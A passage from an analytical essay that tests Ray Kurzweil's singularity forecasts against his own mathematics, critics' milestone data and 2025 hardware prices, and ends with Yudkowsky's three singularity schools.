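Kurzweil's claim that a century of progress would take only 25 years also requires counting each decade at the rate reached at its end. The years from 2020 to 2025, for example, are counted at a rate that progress would not reach until 2030. If the rate rises continuously, a century of progress takes about 30 years. The comparison between centuries is safer because, under either method, each decade of the twenty-first century brings 1,024 times as much progress as the corresponding decade of the twentieth.

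The overcount is also small compared with the uncertainty about the doubling time. If the rate doubled every nine and a half years instead of every ten, the correct method would give about 20,000 years after all. With a doubling time of eight years the total is about 67,000, and with twelve it is about 5,600. (Kurzweil thought the doubling time was itself shrinking, but his calculation leaves this out.) A more serious problem is that the figure is in "years of progress", which have no measure comparable to calculations per second for computing power. The only measure is the time between paradigm shifts, and that depends on which events one regards as paradigm shifts.

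In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil also wrote that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take 14 years and the twenty after that only seven. Closing rates would give ten years and then five, while a continuously rising rate gives about 12.5 and 6.6, so this time he was closer to the correct method. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess treated the two figures as the start of an endless halving. He continued the series to 3.5 years, 1.75 and so on, and found that after fifteen steps, less than thirty years in all, the achievements of the whole twentieth century would fit into about eight hours, which he called absurd.

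Endless halving of the intervals would be hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil's rule that the rate doubles every decade gives intervals of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, which shrink much more slowly. Under that rule, the eight-hour century arrives in the 2140s. That is still a startling prediction, but it leaves more than another century for something to interrupt the trend. Bess also objected more generally, without relying on the halving, that exponential processes in the physical world eventually exhaust or disrupt themselves, as a nuclear chain reaction does when it uses up its fuel or blows it apart.

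### Computing power, knowledge and spending

Kurzweil tried to derive double exponential growth from a small model. In it, V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that the amount of knowledge gained each year is proportional to V. Together, these assumptions give dW/dt = kW, where k is a constant, which produces only ordinary exponential growth.

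The loop in which each stage supplies tools for the next therefore gives a constant doubling time. But in Kurzweil's data on 49 calculators and computers, the doubling time shortened. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year. To explain this, he added N, the amount the world spends on computation, and assumed that it also grows exponentially. If N grows as e^(nt), the equation becomes dW/dt = k × e^(nt) × W. The growth rate of knowledge is then k × e^(nt), which itself rises exponentially, so knowledge grows double exponentially.

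Kurzweil made an algebraic error at this point in the 2001 essay. He simplified his solution to a constant times (b^(ct))^(dt) and called it a double exponential. But the two exponents multiply, so (b^(ct))^(dt) is just b^(cdt²), and its growth rate rises only linearly. If the growth rate is 10 per cent in year 10, it is 20 per cent in year 20, 30 in year 30 and 40 in year 40. In his model, with spending that doubles every decade, it would go from 10 per cent to 20, 40 and 80 over the same years. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, has the correct form, in which W is proportional to exp((k/n) × e^(nt)).

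In this model, all the extra acceleration comes from growth in spending, which Kurzweil assumes but does not explain. If spending levelled off, computing power would return to plain exponential growth at the rate it had reached by then.

Kurzweil's curve also requires knowledge to feed back into its own growth in exact proportion, which means the exponent φ in the growth equation given earlier must be exactly 1. If φ is 0.9, because each discovery makes the next one slightly harder, growth settles into a plain exponential even while spending keeps rising. If spending doubles every ten years, for example, knowledge ends up doubling every year, but never faster. If φ is slightly above 1, the model reaches infinity at a finite date.

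Kurzweil called his assumption conservative, since inventions often multiply one another's effects instead of adding to them. But in the appendix he rejected every φ above 1, because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world where matter and energy are apparently finite. He then proposed dW/dt = W + W × ln W, a growth law also included in Moravec's calculations, which gives a double exponential without any spending term. He justified the logarithmic term by arguing that a network with n members is worth about n × log n, because when the Internet doubles in size, it becomes more useful to each user but not twice as useful. This is plausible for the Internet, but knowledge of chip design may not behave like a network, and Kurzweil chose the term because it matched the trend he already had.

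Kurzweil also applied the law to the stock market, with less success. In the essay, dated January 2001, he denied that the economic growth of the 1990s was a bubble. He argued that investors assumed linear growth, and that if they understood exponential growth, share prices would triple, adding $40 trillion to markets then worth about $20 trillion. By 2005, after the dot-com crash, he was calling the rise in share prices between 1997 and 2000 a bubble, "greatly in excess of any reasonable expectation". He still defended the law by distinguishing share prices from Internet use, which he said had grown smoothly through the boom and bust.

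### The fitted formula and its dates

For his forecasts Kurzweil fitted a curve directly to the price-performance of twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This is a true double exponential. It gives 10^−5 calculations per second for 1900, or about one every 28 hours, and about 2.5 billion per second for 2000. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023. The growth rate itself rises slowly, taking about 57 years to double.

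Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing power to turn the curve into predictions about intelligence. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10^16, his estimate of the rate needed to reproduce the functions of all the brain's regions, though he said a detailed simulation of every neuron would need about 10^19. He multiplied by ten billion people to get a figure for all of humanity.

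| Milestone | Calculations per second per $1,000 (2005 brain estimate) | Year |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 10^16 | 2023 |
| One human brain for one cent | 10^21 | 2037 |
| All human brains for $1,000 | 10^26 | 2049 |
| All human brains for one cent | 10^31 | 2059 |

Kurzweil's dates did not change when he halved his estimate of the brain's computing capacity, because computing power doubles in less than a year at that part of the curve. He made the same point in 2001 in reply to the physicist Roger Penrose, who had suggested that tiny structures inside neurons perform quantum computations. Kurzweil calculated that even if these structures made neurons a thousand times as complex, machines would reach the brain's capacity only nine years later, and that a factor of a billion would add about 24 years. The forecast is therefore much less sensitive to errors about the brain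 than to errors about the curve.

Kurzweil thought that producing a mind would take software as well as hardware. He expected the software to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain, with scanners whose resolution was also improving exponentially. In *The Six Epochs* he predicted effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that a judge conversing by text could not tell the machine from a person.

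### A rupture without infinite speed

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil defined the singularity as "technological change so rapid and so profound that it represents a rupture" with all earlier history. This looks like the purest form of the speed definition, and some critics have read it that way. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, identifies the mathematical function that breaks down as "the rate of progress itself".

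But Kurzweil wrote that the growth rates in his mathematics "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and that the event only looks like a break from our present, limited point of view. He stressed that this limitation was temporary, because people would become far more intelligent as they merged with their technology.

He also described the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth, and thought such growth has a "knee of the curve" where it becomes noticeable and then explosive. An exponential curve has neither, because no date on it is special, and people at any date can find a knee close to their own time. In 2001 he thought productivity growth was just entering its explosive phase, in 2005 he thought information technology was beginning to reach the knee, and in 2024 he placed the start of the steep part in the early 2020s.

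Kurzweil's example of the Internet is a better argument. In the 1980s the number of machines on it rose from 20,000 to 80,000 in two years, and the general public noticed nothing. A decade later it rose from 20 million to 80 million in two years. The growth rate was the same both times, but the public noticed the second rise because the number of machines had become large relative to the world's population.

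Just before he gives his definition, Kurzweil asks whether progress can keep speeding up once it is too fast for humans to follow. He concedes that unenhanced humans could not keep up, but argues that a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and a thousand times faster, would experience a year as a millennium. If they became a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour.

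A million hours is about 114 years, so a millionfold increase in speed accounts for the whole century, and a millionfold increase in intelligence adds nothing. Kurzweil expects intelligence to matter, since his scientists use it to redesign their own minds, but he has no figure for how much it adds. Hanson had complained about this gap in 1998.

Superhuman intelligence also plays a different role in Kurzweil's argument than in Vinge's. Vinge used the trend in hardware to estimate when superhuman minds would arrive, and expected those minds to cause whatever came next. Kurzweil treats them as the next paradigm in an acceleration that began billions of years ago. Biological brains have a roughly fixed capacity, and nonbiological intelligence allows the acceleration to continue beyond it.

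Kurzweil expected humans to merge with the new minds rather than be left behind by them. In his account, robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and connect its neurons to computers, until most of a person's thinking was nonbiological. *The Six Epochs* divides the history of the universe into six stages, and the singularity begins with the fifth, the merger of technology with human intelligence. He insisted that the resulting civilisation would still be human, writing that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". The singularity would look like a rupture to people who declined to merge, but those who merged would be able to follow the change.

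### Why 2045

Kurzweil's own figures would not point to 2045 if speed alone defined the singularity. A rate of progress that doubles every decade is about 23 times as high in 2045 as in 2000, which is extraordinary but far from vertical, and it does not reach a hundredfold until 2066. The figures for 2045 are extreme in the level of computing power rather than in its rate of growth. Under the fitted formula, $1,000 buys about 10^15 times as much computing power in 2045 as in 2000, while the doubling time falls only from 14 months to 8 months.

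Kurzweil expected machines to match people by 2029 and wrote that a computer at the human level would "necessarily soar past it". If the singularity is defined as the arrival of the first machine more intelligent than a human, it should therefore come soon after 2029, perhaps fifteen years before the date he gave.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how Kurzweil's book dates the singularity to 2045. In the book's projection, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world spends $10^12 a year on computation, enough for a billion such purchases. Each year therefore adds 10^26 calculations per second, about the capacity of all human brains together. Kurzweil did not regard this as the singularity because the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second, and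 the yearly addition is a billion times the capacity of all human brains. The book's appendix puts that price in 2049, so the 2045 date is about four years early on Kurzweil's own curve.

AI Impacts could not see why the threshold should be a billion. The figure might make sense as an upper limit, by which something disruptive must surely have happened. But if machines equal to the whole of humanity are produced every year in the early 2030s, that already looks disruptive. Kurzweil also compares one year's hardware production with all existing brains, when he should compare total hardware with them, though this probably changes little. His argument is weakest on software, because he argues that it will develop fast without comparing its pace with that of hardware.

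On the fitted curve, a threshold a thousand times lower would bring the singularity forward by only about seven years. The threshold matters more for the definition, because Kurzweil dates the singularity by the amount of intelligence. He gave the same reason in an interview on WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, saying that by 2045 the intelligence of the human-machine civilisation would have multiplied a billionfold, a transformation so profound "that we call it a singularity". *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017) quotes him predicting human-level AI in 2029 and, in 2045, the point when humans multiply "our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with it.

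### What changed by 2024

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates but made the merger central to his definition. He now defines the singularity as the event in which people merge with AI and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. He calls the word a metaphor for our inability to comprehend such a change with our current intelligence, and repeats that rates of change will not become infinite. His description still includes speed, but no longer begins with it as it did in 2005.

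In the introduction to the new book, Kurzweil narrows the law to information technologies such as computing, which become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next stage easier to design. He gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, compared with about a year in 2001 and 2005. His chart of price-performance from 1939 to 2023 is a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means plain exponential growth. He writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, whereas the fitted formula implies a factor of more than 200,000 by 2023.

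Kurzweil has kept the date of 2045, but the size of the expansion he expects by then has also changed, from a billionfold to "many millions-fold". The two figures may not be comparable, since he has sometimes applied the first to civilisation and applies the second to individual minds. The smaller figure fits the slower growth. He expects the nonbiological part of our minds to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part when people first connect their brains to the cloud in the 2030s. At sixteen months per doubling, another factor of a thousand takes just over thirteen years, so thousands in the early 2030s become millions by about 2045.

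Kurzweil is less consistent about who will be in charge. In 2001 he wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control", and in BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* he describes the singularity of 2045 as the point "where we no longer have control of AI". But in his 2024 book he predicts that AI will become an extension of ourselves and that people will enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt. These statements are compatible only if "we" means different people in each, and the people who lose control are those who have not merged with AI.

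## Whether progress follows Kurzweil's curve: the tests since 2002

Two of Kurzweil's claims can be tested. He says that major historical events arrive at ever shorter intervals, and that the computing power a fixed sum of money buys grows double exponentially. Critics have questioned his historical data, the conclusions he draws from the shape of an exponential curve, and the mechanism he expects to keep progress accelerating.

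### Where the milestones come from

The charts of history in *The Singularity Is Near* use data from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who rejects the book's conclusion. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) combined thirteen lists of turning points since the big bang, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", a list from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and one by the biochemist Paul Boyer. He grouped their 302 dates into 28 "canonical" milestones, the last of which is the Internet.

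The events on such a list depend on what its author knows and cares about, and people know and care more about the recent past. Of the twenty entries on the American Museum of Natural History's list, three (writing, the pyramids and Columbus's voyage) fall within the last 6,300 years, and none falls within the 75 million years between the first known birds and the extinction of the dinosaurs. Modis's method gives Columbus's voyage the same importance as the formation of the Milky Way.

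Sagan's list shows how much a list's format can affect how fast history appears to change. He compressed the history of the universe into a single year, so one second stands for about 475 years. His last eleven entries, from the first dynasties of Egypt to the present, are all 400 to 500 years apart, apparently because he found an entry for every second. Judged by those entries alone, history has not sped up in 4,800 years. Sagan's list was the only one of the twelve outside lists that covered the twentieth century, so for the period that matters most, Modis relied mainly on a list he had made himself.

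Kurzweil used the data with fewer reservations than Modis had. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) complained that some of it was weak (one list was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online) and that two of the sets were not independent of the rest. Kurzweil had also counted the average of thirteen lists as another list, and claimed fifteen independent sources.

On his best-known charts, Kurzweil plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, with both axes logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line, but the choice of events could produce such a line without any underlying law. Because the next event is also in the past, the gap can't be longer than the event's age, so no point can lie above the diagonal. If a list includes a few events from each power of ten of elapsed time, its points will lie just below the diagonal.

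The fourteen milestones in Modis (2026), *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, follow this pattern. Fire comes 700,000 years before the year 2000 and language 400,000 years after fire, so the gap is 57 per cent of fire's age. For all twelve milestones before the Internet, the gap to the next milestone is between 44 and 90 per cent of the milestone's age. The difference between gap and age hardly shows on a chart that spans four powers of ten.

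A straight line of this kind can appear without any acceleration. Suppose important inventions had arrived at a steady rate of one a century, and a historian with room for only ten chose those of 100, 200, 400, 800 years ago and so on. The gap between each invention and the next on the list would be half the earlier one's age, and the chart would be straight.

The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium, 2006) that the line also puts the singularity at whatever date the chart is drawn. Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the present, and the journalist Kevin Drum had extended it to the day he was writing, which put the singularity on that day. Kelly noted that someone who drew the same chart in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was happening in 1800.

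Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid", for the reasons Kelly gave. He wrote that a straight line can be a basis for forecasts only if time is on an ordinary scale and new paradigms are available to continue the trend. He said the log-log charts were meant to show only that paradigm shifts have accelerated. This is a fair defence of his dates, which he derived from computing power and not from milestones. However, the charts are poor evidence of acceleration, since they would look much the same without it. Few people doubt that inventions came faster in the twentieth century than in the Stone Age, but we cannot tell from these lists how much faster.

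### Modis's S-curve

Modis wanted to know whether the acceleration would continue. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. He plotted the added complexity against milestone number, from 1 to 28, and fitted an exponential and a logistic curve (an S-curve).

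Modis's exponential is steeper than the name suggests because it describes growth per milestone rather than per year. Each gap between milestones is about 47 per cent of the one before. After the Internet, which he dated to 1995, the gaps would be 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on, with infinitely many milestones in about 25 years. In calendar time this is hyperbolic growth, with a true singularity at the end. Modis found it absurd that people alive in the 2020s should witness all the change that can ever take place, and he took this as a reason to favour the logistic curve. On that curve complexity grew fastest around 1990, and the next gaps would be 38, 45 and 69 years.

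Modis gave the logistic fit a confidence level of 70 per cent and the exponential 30 per cent. These figures measure how often random error alone would produce a misfit at least as large as the one observed, not the chance that each curve is right. By that standard, both curves are acceptable. They diverge only at the last few milestones, which came largely from his own list. He had no second source from which to estimate the errors in those milestones, so he assigned them an average error. By 2006 he thought there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously".

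Modis also tried the method on thirteen "critical transitions" that Richard Coren had compiled for a book on evolution. The peak came out around 1860, which Modis described as exceptionally good agreement with 1990, though he allowed that it had to be fortuitous. The two dates are close on a scale of fifteen billion years, but a method that can barely distinguish them cannot show whether acceleration ended before or after the invention of the computer.

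In an update to the 2002 paper, Modis wrote that the exponential had implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, none of which had appeared, while the logistic implied one in about 2033. This counts against the hyperbolic reading if one accepts his judgement of what a milestone is. Someone who counts the smartphone as a milestone could say that the one forecast for 2008 arrived in 2007.

Modis now counts AI, together with big data and social media, as the fourteenth milestone on his shorter list and dates it to 2023. The 28-year gap since the Internet is closer to the logistic curve's 38 years than to the exponential's 13.4. But the two previous gaps were 46 years each, so by his own measure complexity grew faster after 1995 than before, although he had forecast in 2002 that milestones would become less frequent. His new curve peaks between the Internet and AI. He now places the slowdown in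 the future and expects the next cluster of milestones around 2050.

The new fit matches the first thirteen milestones with an R², a measure of how closely two sets of numbers vary together, of 0.98. In 2006 Modis had criticised Kurzweil for presenting R² as a sign of quality, because a poor fit can have a high R². The R² of the new fit depends almost entirely on the last four values, since the earlier ones are close to zero on an ordinary scale. Modis reports no exponential fit for comparison. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* argues more generally that one can read the 2002 series either as the first half of an S-curve or as the approach to a singularity.

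Kurzweil accepts that every exponential eventually turns into an S-curve, but he places the limits far in the future. He also objected that a shorter gap between milestones does not always mean more complexity, since mass extinctions reduce complexity. Modis answered that the world was always more complex by the next milestone than it had been before the catastrophe.

Kurzweil's rule that the rate of progress doubles every ten years fits Modis's list of milestones poorly. Under that rule, the second half of the twentieth century should contain 32 times as much progress as the first half. But Modis's list has a gap of about half a century between milestones, followed by another of nearly the same length. Either the later events were far more important than the earlier ones, or the rule is wrong. We can't tell which from the list, because it treats all milestones as equally important.

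### Innovations per head

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, counted more than 7,000 innovations from a published chronology of science and technology instead of choosing a few events. He divided the number in each decade by the world's population and found that innovations per head peaked in 1873. By the early 2000s they had fallen to about seven a year per billion people, roughly the rate of 1600, and he expected them to reach the level of the Dark Ages in 2024. US patents per head peaked later, in 1915. Huebner suggested that technology was approaching a limit, set either by what is economically worthwhile or by the human brain.

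Kurzweil told *New Scientist* that the list of events was arbitrary and no basis for measuring innovation. The futurist John Smart argued that more and more innovation happens inside complex products and automated systems, where people compiling chronologies are unlikely to notice it. Long chronologies may also undercount recent inventions, which is the opposite of the bias in short lists of milestones. Nobody yet knows which inventions of the last twenty years will matter, so a careful editor leaves many of them out.

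The division by population matters even more. The world had over four times as many people in 2005 as in 1873, so a constant number of innovations a year would appear as a fall of more than three quarters in the rate per person. Most of the added people lived in countries that did little research at the time. Huebner's figure roughly measures how productive people are at inventing, which bears on whether growth can last. But the speed definition concerns the total number of innovations, which can rise while the number per person falls.

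Huebner's peak comes more than a century before the one Modis first found, though both concluded that acceleration had ended. According to *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, which singles out their debate, few well-grounded studies describe technological development systematically. A singularity defined by the speed of technological change in general therefore lacks an agreed measure of that speed.

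### A knee that moves

In *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006), Kurzweil wrote that exponential growth "turns explosive and profoundly transformative" beyond the "knee of the curve". An exponential has no knee, but it always seems to have one near the right edge of the chart, as the blog post *singularity is near* (2005) pointed out.

The apparent knee also moves when the units change. Suppose a quantity stands at 1 in the year 2000 and doubles every ten years. If the knee is defined as the point where the curve starts to gain one unit a year, it falls in 2038. If the same quantity is measured in units a tenth of the size, it stands at 10 in 2000 and the knee moves to 2005. This is because multiplying an exponential by ten has the same effect as sliding it along the time axis, in this case by 33 years. Modis showed this with four charts of one exponential, in which the knee moved from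 time 70 to time 7 as he enlarged the vertical scale.

Kelly concluded that the singularity is "always near". He reproduced charts by Philip Winston in which a curve appears to turn vertical thirty years ahead. When Winston continued the curve for another ten years and rescaled the axis, the part that had looked vertical became nearly flat, and a new vertical part appeared at the end.

In his reply, Kurzweil agreed that an exponential is smooth, looks the same everywhere and contains no discrete event. He said that "singularity" refers to a black hole's event horizon, the boundary beyond which outsiders cannot see, not a point of infinity. He still maintained that growth becomes explosive "once the curve reaches transformative levels", and again gave the Internet as his example.

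This is a good answer to Kelly. Kurzweil can fix a date by comparing the curve with something outside it, such as the number of people in the world or the capacity of a human brain. Changing the units doesn't move the date, because both quantities change together. But the singularity then depends on how high the curve has risen rather than how fast it is rising. If the comparison is with the human brain, the speed definition becomes much closer to the intelligence definition.

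Modis used the idea of a knee in the curve to argue against Kurzweil. He reasoned that every real exponential is part of an S-curve, and he compared the level at the knee with the ceiling. World population was at 28 per cent of its expected ceiling when the population explosion began, if it began in 1950, or 8 per cent if it began in the seventeenth century. He put the knee at 10 per cent of the ceiling for US oil production and about 3 per cent for Moore's law. He concluded that no trend should grow more than a hundredfold beyond its knee.

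Modis used the knee as a fixed point to measure from, although he had just shown that it depends on the observer. The rule has also failed, because computing power per dollar has grown about 11,200-fold since 2005, when Kurzweil placed information technology near its knee.

The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam objected to the word "singularity" itself in a 2014 debate with the journalist George Dvorsky, published as *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* Naam argued that a singularity is a division by zero, where a value goes from finite to infinite, and that nothing like this follows from smarter-than-human AI, because being twice as intelligent as a human does not enable a machine to make itself infinitely intelligent. Dvorsky replied, much as Kurzweil had, that nobody claims that AI will become infinitely intelligent. He expected AI to quickly reach a very high but finite level,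 and understood the term as a horizon beyond which we cannot predict.

Naam replied that if nothing goes to infinity, people should stop using the word "singularity", since they mean different things by it and it encourages "magical reasoning". Dvorsky agreed to retire it. The complaint is sound for Kurzweil's curves, which stay finite, but weaker against Vinge, who had said in 1998 that he was not claiming anything would become infinite.

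### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2011) that a singularity on Kurzweil's timetable would require a massive acceleration in our understanding of the brain. They doubted this would happen, writing that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more" (reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011), because closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons. They called this the "complexity brake".

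Kurzweil plotted computing power, but the brake applies to discoveries about the brain. Computing power can double every year while each new discovery takes longer than the last. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* presents the argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software requires a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or the creation of something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that such an understanding was unlikely by 2045.

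Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was parodying. Allen's essay cited only the 2001 article and ignored the arguments of the 2005 book. Kurzweil had made one of those arguments in his reply to Kelly, where he said that the genome must contain the brain's design and that, without its repetitions, the genome comes to only 30 to 100 million bytes. He therefore estimated that the design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain, much of which repeats the same patterns with random variation.

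The genome does limit how much information it takes to grow a brain, given a cell that can read it and a world to learn from, but it does not show how hard the brain is to understand. A few lines of computer code can produce behaviour that nobody can predict without running the code, and genomes did not evolve to be easy for engineers to understand. Kurzweil estimated in 2006 that researchers would reverse-engineer the several hundred regions of the brain within about twenty years. Those twenty years are over and neuroscientists are nowhere near doing so, which means Allen and Greaves were right on this point.

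Yet the complexity brake has not stopped AI, because developers train neural networks on enormous amounts of data and use very little detailed neuroscience. This approach is closest to creating something from scratch. Kurzweil had expected most of the software to come from studying the brain, and Allen and Greaves based their main objection on the same expectation.

Naam proposed a more general limit on progress. He told Dvorsky that for many interesting problems, exponentially more computing power brings something like linear progress, which is close to Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint". He also cited drug development, where progress has been slowing exponentially, a trend researchers call "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards).

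*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that Moore's law had become harder to sustain. It estimated research effort by dividing spending on semiconductor research by the wages of skilled workers. Chip density had doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling now took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Hanson had pointed to the same pattern in his exchange with Yudkowsky in 1998.

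Their result gives a rough value for φ, the feedback exponent. An eighteenfold rise in research effort over some four decades is about 7 per cent a year, while doubling every two years is about 35 per cent a year in continuous terms. If growth stays constant while effort rises, φ falls short of 1 by the ratio of the two rates, about 0.2. A φ of about 0.8 is too low for Kurzweil's double exponential, and growth would slow if research effort stopped rising. Kurzweil was right that people would keep spending more to sustain the trend, but the extra spending has maintained growth without producing the acceleration he derived from it.

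### The formula and the hardware of 2025

The formula that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines gives about 5 × 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000 for 2025, and 10^17 for 2026. For comparison, Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. According to Nvidia's specifications, it performs about 105 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, a common precision in general computing. That is about 5 × 10^13 per $1,000, a thousandth of the formula's figure for 2025.

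Several allowances narrow the gap. US prices have not quite doubled since 2000, so if the formula uses 2000 dollars, the card does nearly twice as well. Neural networks can often work with much less precise numbers, and Nvidia advertises about 3,350 trillion 4-bit operations a second, assuming the chip can skip half of them. Kurzweil made a hundredfold allowance for neural-network calculations.

| How one counts the card's speed | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Shortfall against the formula for 2025 | Year for which the formula gives this value |
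|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers | 5 × 10^13 | 1,000-fold | 2016 |
| 32-bit numbers, dollars of 2000 | 10^14 | 500-fold | 2017 |
| 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's best case | 1.7 × 10^15 | 30-fold | 2020 |
| 32-bit numbers with Kurzweil's allowance | 5 × 10^15 | 10-fold | 2022 |

Combining 4-bit arithmetic with the hundredfold allowance would put the card ahead of the formula, but much of that would count the same saving twice. The figures also overstate the card's performance for its price, because they use peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach, and leave out the cost of the rest of the computer. On any reasonable count the hardware is behind the formula, though the curve is so steep that even a thousandfold shortfall would mean a delay of only nine years.

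One card cannot show the shape of the trend, but Kurzweil's own later figures give a good indication that it is a single exponential. A double exponential requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, but his figure of sixteen months since 2005 is longer than the fourteen months that the formula gives for 2000. Some of the upward bend in the older chart came from the slowly improving calculating machines of the early twentieth century, which his straighter chart from 1939 onwards leaves out.

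Modis had predicted something like this. He pointed out that Kurzweil found double exponentials only when dividing performance by price, and he regarded both performance and price as S-curves. A price that follows a falling S-curve drops by a growing percentage each year at first, and then by a steady one. The growth rate of the ratio can therefore rise for a time, but not indefinitely.

### Superintelligence with or without the curve

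The failure of the double exponential delays Kurzweil's dates by less than one might expect. He predicted that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one human brain, 10^16 calculations per second, in 2023. If price-performance keeps doubling every sixteen months from the graphics card's level, it will do so in about 2028 on the 4-bit count and 2035 on the 32-bit count. A machine mind does not have to cost as little as $1,000, either. At the card's list price, 10^16 calculations per second on 32-bit numbers already cost less than $200,000 in 2025, which any company that wants to build such a machine could afford.

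Some of the strongest critics of the curve accept that machines may surpass us. Naam said he believed "100%" that smarter-than-human machine intelligence is possible in principle, and objected only to the word "singularity" and the timetable. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he expected no strong AI soon, partly because few people had an incentive to work on it and very little work was under way. That reason no longer holds. Allen and Greaves also thought a singularity "might one day occur", but only a very long time from now.

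A perfect double exponential would not have guaranteed superintelligence. Kelly observed that a chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant but cannot build a mind more intelligent than itself. Humans might likewise be able to imagine a greater intelligence but not make one that could make another. Kurzweil answered that chimpanzees lack what it takes to create technology, including a thumb that can manipulate objects precisely, whereas humans have already begun to simulate parts of their own brains. That is a reason to think humans are more capable of the task than chimpanzees, but whether they are capable enough does not depend on how many calculations a dollar buys.

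## The objection that speed is only a consequence of intelligence, 2007 to 2013

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, objected to defining a singularity by speed. In his view superhuman minds would cause the fast change, so the speed definition describes only an effect. He based this objection on the idea that the price of computing may be the wrong thing to watch if it does not determine whether people can build a superhuman mind.

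Yudkowsky's own first argument had been about speed. He wrote the essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, and in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, Yudkowsky (2001) still opened by asking what happens when computing speeds double every two years and AIs do the research. His answer, which Papworth (2005) copied out in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, was the loop that Chalmers later called a speed explosion. The doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and so on, adding up to four years. Yudkowsky calculated from the hardware trend and an estimate of the brain's processing power that machines would match the brain in 2021, which would have put the end of the series in 2025.

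Hanson had attacked this loop in 1998, and Yudkowsky later wrote on his website that he considered everything he had produced up to 2002 "completely obsolete".

By then the institute had a definition that did not require any particular speed. In April 2004 the blog post *The Singularity Institute* quoted it, describing the singularity as the event in which humanity becomes capable of "technologically creating smarter-than-human intelligence", by enhancing the brain, linking it to computers or building AI. On this account, speed is a consequence of that event. Technology is a product of intelligence, so the first smarter minds can create still smarter ones, and the effect "snowballs once it occurs". This is close to the view of Vinge, who considered superhumanity the essence of the singularity. The institute also wanted the singularity to happen soon. It said it was devoted solely to creating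 it, and Yudkowsky, in *The Plan to Singularity*, wished his readers a "Singularity-promoting read".

### Three schools

In his September 2007 essay *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky divided the field into three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then under an earlier name, published the essay (MIRI 2007).

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
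|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive, AI included | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far, and once technology improves on them the future will differ in kind | Only a mind at least as intelligent can know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
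| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky holds that the core claims support one another, but he does not explain how. One explanation is that if technology accelerates, the tools for improving minds will arrive sooner. Improved minds will then speed up technology further, and they will probably shape a stranger world than humans would.

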